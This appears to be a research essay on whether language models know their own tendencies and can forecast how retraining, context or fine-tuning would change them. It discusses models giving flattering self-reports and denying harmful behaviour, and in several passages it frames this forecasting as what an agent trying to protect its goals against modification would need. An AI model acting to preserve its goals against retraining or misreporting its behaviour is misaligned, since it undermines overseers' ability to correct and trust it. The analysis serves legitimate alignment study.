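Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general. A model's answers also matched other models' behaviour (correlation 0.25) almost as well as its own (0.27). Naming the model mainly made the answers more flattering, as models reported less harmful behaviour for themselves than for a typical agent. Larger models were no better at telling which tendencies were their own.

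Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned from text about AI assistants how such assistants behave, and that ordinary training does not reward models for tracking their own tendencies. Even a record of a model's past behaviour was no more useful to that model than to other models that read it.

They also repeated the training by Binder and colleagues. The training raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on single prompts from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent and Qwen3-30B's from 34.2 to 70.2 per cent. But when the same trained models described their tendencies, the correlation between their descriptions and their behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19 for Llama and from 0.13 to 0.20 for Qwen.

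Their hypothesis would explain both the positive and the negative results. The activations of the pass that produces a reply already contain that reply, so training only has to connect them to the forecast. No single pass contains a rate over many situations, and the weights produce that rate without containing a record of it. Training can therefore only add a stored fact, such as "on questions of this kind, 83 per cent", which would explain why gains stayed close to the kinds of question used in training.

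One way to test the hypothesis would be to show a model all the questions in a group and ask for a single rate, then ask about each question separately and average the answers. If combining many cases is the obstacle, the average should be more accurate than the single rate. A more direct test would train a simple classifier to predict the model's rates from its activations. Success would suggest that the information is present but isn't reflected in the model's answers, and failure would suggest that it is absent.

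### Training a self-model changes the behaviour

A summary that a network learns of its own behaviour describes the behaviour its weights produced at the time. Learning the summary changes the weights, so even training a network to predict itself can make what it learned out of date. Blandfort and Pawar measured this by training four models on records of their own answers to yes-or-no questions. They then tested forecasts of how much more often each model endorsed a behaviour when "yes" was the endorsing answer than when "no" was. The first three columns of figures are correlations, and the last is the size of the change in behaviour.

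| Model | Before training | After, with new behaviour | After, with old behaviour | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

Gemma's behaviour barely changed, so its forecasts matched its old and new behaviour equally well. Qwen's forecasts matched its old behaviour more closely than its new behaviour, while Llama's matched its new behaviour more closely. Blandfort and Pawar say that the trained Llama partly describes the model it used to be, but this description fits Qwen's results better.

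Repeating the training on the new behaviour may bring the model's report closer to what it does. Suppose a model gives in to users 40 per cent of the time, and teaching it to report the number n changes its actual rate to 25 + n/2. Teaching it to report 40 makes the actual rate 45. Starting again from the original model and teaching it 45 makes the rate 47.5, and further rounds approach 50, where the report and the behaviour agree. This is a self-consistent forecast like those discussed earlier, but given to the model through training instead of the prompt. If training affected the behaviour more strongly, for instance if the actual rate changed by two points for each point in the taught number, repeated rounds would move the report and the behaviour further apart.

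The training can also make a model easier to predict. On a test of discrimination, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.41. But the average behaviour of other models also became a better predictor of Gemma's, by 0.12, because training had made Gemma more like them. Blandfort and Pawar subtract this and count only the remaining 0.29 as a gain in self-knowledge. For Llama, the same subtraction left no gain after the single-prompt training. Binder and colleagues had checked a similar explanation for their own results by selecting prompts on which behaviour was equally varied before and after training. The advantage in self-prediction persisted.

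### When an old summary still holds

A coarse description of a network's behaviour stays true after its weights change as long as the behaviour stays within the range the description covers. After its first training step, the small network's output for (2, 1) fell from 4 to about 3.30. The stored summaries "the output is 4" and "the output is above 3.5" would now be wrong, but "the output is positive" would still be right. Similarly, "it usually refuses requests like this" stays true if a model's refusal rate drops from 97 to 80 per cent.

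A summary can also stay correct because it changes with the behaviour. If one vector makes a model choose risky options and also call itself risk-seeking, training that weakens the vector may weaken both. But the summary may not change with the behaviour, because safety training can teach a model to deny harmful behaviour whatever it does. On one of the tests of harmful behaviour, models gave the same denial in almost every situation, and the single-prompt training did not change that.

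Knowledge about AI assistants in general holds up best when a network is modified, because it does not depend on one model's weights. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4 per cent of the reliable variation in which subjects models find hard is specific to each model, compared with as much as 97 per cent of the variation in how well models follow rules when acting as agents. If models from different companies find the same subjects hard, a slightly modified copy probably will too.

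What a network has learned about its own behaviour gives the same forecast for the original and the copy, so it cannot show what difference a change would make. An agent trying to protect its goals needs to know that difference. A stored summary alone doesn't show whether a particular change has made it false, and the network can compute a forecast with the new weights only after the change has happened.

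### Making the network easier to model

Training a network to predict itself can also make it more predictable. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained small networks both to recognize handwritten digits and to output the activations of their own hidden layer. Self-prediction added a penalty to the training loss, equal to the average squared difference between the predicted and actual activations, multiplied by a number that set the importance of self-prediction. The predicted and actual activations both depend on the network's weights, so training can reduce the penalty by improving the prediction or by making the activations easier to predict.

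The researchers removed the extra outputs after training and compared the networks with ordinary ones. The self-predicting networks' final-layer weights were usually closer to zero, and their real log canonical threshold (RLCT), an estimate of effective complexity, was lower. Making self-prediction more important generally strengthened both effects. Networks that classified photographs or film reviews also became simpler.

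The RLCT should affect how long a self-model stays accurate. It describes how quickly the range of good weight settings shrinks as the allowed penalty gets smaller. Suppose a network has two weights, x and y, whose best values are zero. If the penalty is x² + y², the settings with a penalty below 0.0001 form a disc with an area of about 0.0003. If the penalty is x² alone, y can take any value, and the good settings form a strip with an area of 0.02 per unit of y. The RLCT is 1 in the first case and ½ in the second. With a lower RLCT, more small changes to the weights leave performance almost the same, so an old summary of that performance should stay accurate after more of them. Premakumar and colleagues did not test this, and performance on one task is weak evidence of how a network behaves elsewhere.

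In their digit networks, the output layer received the same activations it had to predict, so the networks could have solved the task perfectly by copying them, without becoming simpler. They became simpler anyway, which shows that adding the self-prediction task changes what training finds. It doesn't show that a good self-model requires a simpler network.

Training a network to predict itself also has a limit, because a network whose activations never changed would be perfectly predictable but could not recognize anything. When self-prediction had a weight of 20 or 50 in networks with only 64 or 128 hidden units, some networks failed to learn the digits. At more moderate weights, accuracy changed little.

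In these experiments, training updated the self-model and the rest of the network together, so the self-model could keep up with each change. If later training altered the network without continuing the self-prediction task, nothing would correct the self-model's errors.

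## Estimating the effect of a change without running the changed network

We can use calculus to estimate how a change to a network's weights would affect its output, which the network's knowledge of its current behavior doesn't show. The gradient of an output gives the rate at which the output changes as each weight increases. Multiplying each rate by the planned change in its weight and adding the products gives a first-order estimate, which assumes the rates stay constant as the weights change.

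### A network with two weights

A network that multiplies its input by 2 and the result by 3 turns an input of 1 into 6. The output rises at a rate of 3 as the first weight increases, and at a rate of 2 as the second does. If a change would lower the first weight by 0.04 and the second by 0.06, the estimated change in output is 3 × (−0.04) + 2 × (−0.06) = −0.24, which gives 5.76. The changed network outputs 1.96 × 2.94 = 5.7624, so the estimate is off by only 0.0024.

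A change 100 times as large lowers the weights by 4 and 6, to −2 and −3. The estimated change in output is now −24, which gives an output of −18. But the changed network outputs (−2) × (−3) = 6, the same as the original network. The error comes from leaving out the product of the two weight changes, which is 0.04 × 0.06 = 0.0024 for the small change and 4 × 6 = 24, or 10,000 times as much, for the large one.

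A gradient estimate can miss an effect completely when a unit passes on zero. In the small network from the first section, the input (1, 2) gives unit B a sum of −1, so B passes on zero and the output is 7.5. The gradient for each of B's input weights is zero, so the estimated effect of changing them is also zero. This is correct if B's second weight rises from −1 to −0.6, but if it rises to 0.5, B switches on and the output falls to 3.5.

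### What the estimate costs

The estimate takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. For a change to all 27 billion of Gemma's weights, that is 5.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, the same as running the changed copy on one token. The estimate saves operations only if the copy would have to process more than one token, or if the change can be described compactly, as a low-rank change can.

The estimate saves much more depth. All the multiplications can happen at once, and adding the 27 billion products takes 35 rounds. The best available upper bound for running the copy is 11,662 steps. However, the estimate requires the gradient, and the usual method of computing it adds a backward pass to the forward one, so a network could not fit this calculation into its own forward pass.

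Another method, forward-mode differentiation, carries a rate of change along with each activation, so it needs no backward pass. For the larger change above, the first unit outputs 2, with a rate of change of −4, and the output's rate is 3 × (−4) + 2 × (−6) = −24, as before. The method adds little depth but roughly triples the multiplications, and each layer needs both its weights and the planned changes to them. In practice, an outside program with full access to the weights makes first-order estimates. The simulator TinT approximates gradients within a forward pass, but only those of the much smaller model inside it.

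### Changes to the training data

People often know how they would change the training data but not how that would change the weights. Influence functions apply the first-order estimate to this case. Each training example has an importance, which is normally 1, and removing the example sets it to 0. An example's influence is the rate at which the trained model's output changes with that importance.

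In the earlier one-weight example, training towards an output of 0 and then 2 moved the weight from 1 to 0.5 and then to 1.25. The first example lowered the weight by 0.5, and the second step halved this shift, so removing the first example should add 0.25 to the final weight. The second example raised the weight by 0.75, so removing it should subtract 0.75. Both estimates are exactly right. Added together, they predict a weight of 0.75 if neither example is used, but without any training the weight stays at 1. The sum is wrong because each estimate is for removing one example while keeping the other.

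Early methods for estimating a training example's effect avoided following the whole training run by assuming that training had reached a minimum of the penalty. The effect then depends on the Hessian, a table of how each weight's gradient changes as any weight changes. For 52 billion weights, the table would have 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) approximated it well enough to study models of that size. They found that a training text's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order.

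Later tests cast doubt on such estimates. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. One reason is the error in approximating the Hessian, and another is that fine-tuning may not have reached a minimum. A third, more fundamental reason is that a change in the weights need not bring a corresponding change in behaviour. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) reported somewhat more positive results in *Under the Influence*. When they retrained small language models on controlled data, high-influence examples were relevant on average, though not always in the way the researchers were looking for.

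#### Following the whole training run

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) compute the exact first-order effect of changing the training data by following the gradient backwards through every training step. They fix all the randomness in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, so there is a definite answer to how one particular model would have turned out with different data.

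Researchers test such predictions by removing many random subsets of the data, retraining the model each time, and comparing the real errors with the predicted ones. They measure the agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the predictions put the retrained models in exactly the right order and 0 when they have no relation to the results. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) repeats the test of MAGIC on other training runs, and *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models learning arithmetic from scratch.

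| Test of MAGIC | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom: image classifier, 1% of data removed | 0.96 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom: fine-tuning of Gemma 2B, 1% removed | 0.97 |
| Chen and colleagues: image classifier, 1% removed | 0.91 |
| Chen and colleagues: image classifier, 5% removed | 0.78 |
| Chen and colleagues: fine-tuning of a 92M language model, 1% or 5% removed | above 0.99 |
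| Lee and colleagues: 100 steps of training, 152M language model | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| Lee and colleagues: entire training run, 86M language model | 0.17 to 0.22 |

Older methods scored about 0.25 on Ilyas and Engstrom's image classifier and no better than guessing on Gemma 2B. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports a score of only 0.11 for its own method on a language model with 14 million weights, after a wide search for the best settings. That test was harder because each retrained model used half of the data.

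MAGIC is therefore very accurate for small changes to a short fine-tuning run. It becomes less accurate as more data is removed, for the same reason that the two estimates for the one-weight network don't add up.

Long training runs are a greater problem. In Lee and colleagues' full run, the gradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent with each step the calculation went back. Over 30,518 steps, even the lower rate multiplies it by about 10⁵³, far above the usual 32-bit limit of about 3 × 10³⁸. Almost 45 per cent of the scores were infinite or undefined. Capping the gradient removed these values, but the remaining scores hardly predicted the results of retraining. In one test, the correlation fell to −0.08 with only 400 steps, although the batch size had also changed. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026), which studies related first-order methods, finds that one of their main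 errors depends on the step size and the length of the run.

Lee and colleagues also tried a much simpler estimate, which compares the gradient of each training example with the gradient of the test question at the starting weights. This estimate is the closest to what a network could work out from its present weights alone, and it barely correlated with the results of retraining. The test is demanding because the retrained models differ only in which blocks of text were left out of training. It may be much easier to predict that training on arithmetic will improve arithmetic.

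#### Coarser predictions about training

When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the new ranking of individual text blocks by importance barely correlated with the old one (0.09 at most). Patterns across types of data did carry over, with worked examples and simple arithmetic facts always overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

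These patterns still did not predict the size of a large change. The worked examples' scores averaged close to zero because helpful and harmful blocks cancelled out. But when the researchers removed all the worked examples from a longer stretch of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same number of random blocks.

*Learned, Then Lost* (2026) compares two training runs that were identical except for one 194-token passage at step 200 of 9,536. The final weights were 44 per cent as far apart as those of models trained from different random seeds. But the barrier between them, the rise in error along a straight line from one set of weights to the other, was only 3 per cent as high as between those models. An exact forecast of the final weights would have to account for the passage, but a forecast of performance could probably leave it out.

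All these methods depend on training being smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's importance roughly doubles its effect. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that many standard training procedures are not smooth, and that no simple estimate is likely to work for them. Engineers can often alter the procedure to make it smoother, or start the analysis after a few hundred steps. These estimates are least reliable where fine-tuning has abrupt or unexpectedly broad effects, because a rate of change measured at the present weights does not reveal a sudden jump further on.

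#### When prediction is cheaper than retraining

In practice, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and it needs a separate calculation for every test question. For one question about one change to the data, retraining takes less computation and gives an exact answer. MAGIC saves computation when comparing many changes, because a single calculation covers all possible subsets of the data.

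Chen and colleagues reduce the computation needed for large sets of questions. One backward calculation can measure a weighted sum of several questions, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. With 100 calculations for 500 questions and 1 per cent of the data removed, their method reached a correlation of 0.45 on the image classifier and 0.55 on the language model. These scores are well below MAGIC's, but the method uses a fifth as many backward calculations, plus a forward calculation for each, which takes less compute.

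Including the interactions that first-order methods leave out can make the estimate more accurate. For the one-weight network, the interaction between the two examples is 0.25. Adding it to the predicted 0.75 gives 1, the correct weight for the untrained network. A trillion examples would have about 5 × 10²³ such pairs, far too many to store. In *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, Gunn (2026) instead calculates and stores how the training run responds to random mixtures of changes in the examples' importance, then uses these responses to estimate the effect of removing any small set of examples.

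Gunn proves that the error can be made as small as the user likes. For an error of ε, a prediction takes about 1/ε² times as much computation as reading the removed examples and running the model once, ignoring some smaller factors. The stored results take up as much space as 1/ε² models. For an error of 0.01, that factor is 10,000. This is far less computation than retraining a large model, but far more than a network could do in one forward pass. The proof assumes that training is stable, meaning that interactions quickly become negligible as they involve more examples. Gunn tested this assumption only in small experiments with microgpt, a minimal language model.

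In each of these methods, a program outside the network makes the prediction. It has the weights and the training data, and usually a record of the run or the means to repeat it. A network answering a question has none of these unless someone puts them in its input, and most of them would not fit there.

### Context that acts as a change of weights

A network can run some altered versions of itself by reading a prompt, because context can have the same effect on a layer as a rank-1 change to its weights. *Learning without training*, by Benoit Dherin and colleagues at Google, proves this for W, the first weight matrix of the feedforward block that follows attention in each layer. If attention outputs the vector v without the context and v + d with it, the context shifts the matrix's output by W × d. Adding the column W × d times the row v, divided by the sum of the squares of v's entries,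 to W produces the same shift without the context.

Suppose units A and B each receive the inputs (2, 1) without the context and (3, 1) with it. With the context, A's sum is 2.5 and B's is 2, so the output is 3.5. The formula adds 0.2 and 0.1 to A's input weights and 0.4 and 0.2 to B's. The changed network then computes the same sums and output from (2, 1), without the context.

This weight change matches the effect of the context only for the question used to calculate it. Suppose another question sets the units to (1, 2), and the context shifts them to (2, 2). The original network outputs 9 with the context, but the changed network outputs 8.7 without it.

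#### The conditions

The theorem requires that v is not all zeros and that the block begins by multiplying its input by a matrix. Most transformers also add attention's result to the block's output, so the shift d also affects the output directly. The theorem accounts for this by changing a constant at the end of the block. It then extends to any number of layers, with a separate weight change in each. In a 10-layer transformer, the two computations agreed to about one part in a million.

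Gemma's layers have no such constant. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* instead adjusts the numbers that rescale the block's output, which works only if none of the values they multiply is zero. The paper proves that the equivalence can fail in a design that normalizes the output without adjustable numbers like these. In tests on Gemma 3 models at 32-bit precision, the changed network without the prompt chose the same tokens as the original network with it. At 16 bits, agreement fell to 87.5 per cent, but a more careful version of the calculation restored it to 100 per cent. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) independently extended the original theorem to every position in the text and to later layers, and checked this on simple regression tasks.

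The network processes the prompt with its usual weights and never calculates the weight change. The equivalent changed network appears only in the mathematical analysis. To produce the answer a particular modified copy would give, the network would need a context that has the same effect as that modification.

#### Changes that no context can imitate

Raising A's first weight from 0.5 to 1 gives A and B sums of 3 and 1 for the input (2, 1). The same algebra shows that a context has this effect if it adds two thirds to both entries. For (1, 2), it would have to add one third to both, and in general it has to add a third of the first entry. One fixed context can imitate this modification for every question only if attention happens to produce the right shift each time.

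For some modifications, no shift works. If all of a unit's input weights are zero, its sum is zero in every context, but a modified copy could have other weights there. Wide layers have a similar limit. Each of the two matrices that begin Gemma's blocks turns 5,376 numbers into 21,504 sums. Changing the inputs can produce only a small part of the possible combinations of sums, and an arbitrary change to the matrix almost always produces a combination outside that part. No context can then reproduce what the modified layer computes, though the final answer may still be the same if the difference doesn't affect later steps.

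There are also far fewer possible prompts than possible settings of the weights. A full context holds 2.4 million bits and the weights hold 432 billion, so most settings have no prompt that singles them out. A prompt is therefore most likely to imitate a modification that people could describe in words, such as a tendency to answer more briefly.

#### Reading the training examples

If the proposed change is further training, the network could read the training examples in its prompt and answer as if it had learned from them. *Learning without training* compares this with fine-tuning in transformers that predict the outputs of linear functions. Reading the examples and fine-tuning on them reduced the error in very similar ways. The weight change equivalent to reading the examples also pointed in a similar direction to the change from fine-tuning.

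The paper also shows that the weight changes produced by successive tokens have the form of gradient descent. This is weaker evidence because, as the paper acknowledges, any sequence of changes has that form for a suitably chosen penalty. The experiments are more convincing, but predicting linear functions is much simpler than predicting whether fine-tuning would change a language model's goals.

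A single fixed weight change can also approximate the effect of a context on many questions. The researchers calculated the exact change for each of up to 100 questions, then fitted one change to all of them. In a one-layer transformer, once they used enough questions for fitting, this change worked almost as well on new questions as on the fitted ones. Calculating the fixed change requires outside access to the weights and activations, whereas reading the context requires only a forward pass.

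### Borrowing the effect from a smaller model

Another approach is to tune a small model and assume that tuning would affect a large one in the same way. Suppose a small model refuses a certain request with odds of 1 to 4 before tuning and 1 to 1 afterwards, so tuning has multiplied the odds by four. If a large untuned model refuses with odds of 1 to 2, the estimate for the large tuned model is 4 to 2, or a probability of about 67 per cent. Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning adjust the odds of every possible next token in this way each time the large model generates a token.

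*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) tested this by combining a large untuned model with the effect of tuning a small one. The combination gave nearly 70 per cent of the improvement in factual accuracy that a large tuned model has over a small tuned one. But factual accuracy depends mostly on the scale of the original training, which the large model had already had, so the result may owe more to the large model's knowledge than to an accurate forecast of how tuning would change it. Helpfulness depends more on the scale of fine-tuning, so it is a harder test of the forecast.

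*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) presents the method as a way for customers to adapt models whose weights they can't change. They need only the large model's scores for the possible next tokens. In both methods, someone first trains the small model, and then an outside program runs all three models and combines their outputs.

A network could in principle do all of this itself. A simulator like TinT trains a small model within a forward pass, and a few more operations could add the effect of that training to the simulator's own output. With little compute, this would estimate what the simulator would output after the same training. The estimate's accuracy would depend on whether training changes the large and small models in similar ways, and the small model may lack the behaviour being studied.

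### Weight changes from a description

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs weights for another network. In 2025, Charakorn and colleagues introduced Text-to-LoRA, a hypernetwork that reads a description of a task and outputs a change to a language model's weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a common fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains only a low-rank change to them. According to *PRISP* (2026), Text-to-LoRA generates the two matrices that make up this change for each chosen layer, without any gradient steps.

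A network may not have to work through every training step to find the result of training. A hypernetwork produces weights directly from a description, and these weights are meant to do the same job as trained ones. It can skip the steps for a new task because it has already been trained, step by step, on many similar tasks.

Before Text-to-LoRA, *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) used a hypernetwork to turn task descriptions into adapters, small extra modules for the layers of a language model. The paper describes generating all the weights of a large model as infeasible and notes that rewording a description could make the results worse. Training on a fixed set of examples does not depend on the wording of a task description, so sensitivity to wording is a sign that a hypernetwork isn't forecasting that training closely.

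Newer hypernetworks accept other kinds of input. *MoEGen* (2026) generates a separate weight change for each input. It also mentions Doc-to-LoRA, which turns a document into a weight change so that the model no longer needs the document in its prompt. Other versions take in a codebase or a skill for an AI agent. In *vSFT* (2026), a hypernetwork changes an agent's weights during use in response to a supervisor's comments.

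Researchers usually judge these weight changes by how well the resulting model performs. A high score does not show that the hypernetwork predicted the result of ordinary training, because models with very different weights can do a task equally well and behave differently elsewhere. This matters for an agent trying to predict a change to its goals, since a goal may affect behaviour outside the task.

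A hypernetwork also predicts weights, not behaviour, so someone still has to run the changed model to find out how it would answer a question. The language model can't easily predict the new weights or run the changed model within its own forward pass. Rank-16 changes to every matrix in Gemma come to 114 million numbers, which the network would have to produce among its activations and then apply, layer by layer, before the pass ended. With *vSFT*, the agent gets its new weights after each comment, and their effect appears in its next run.
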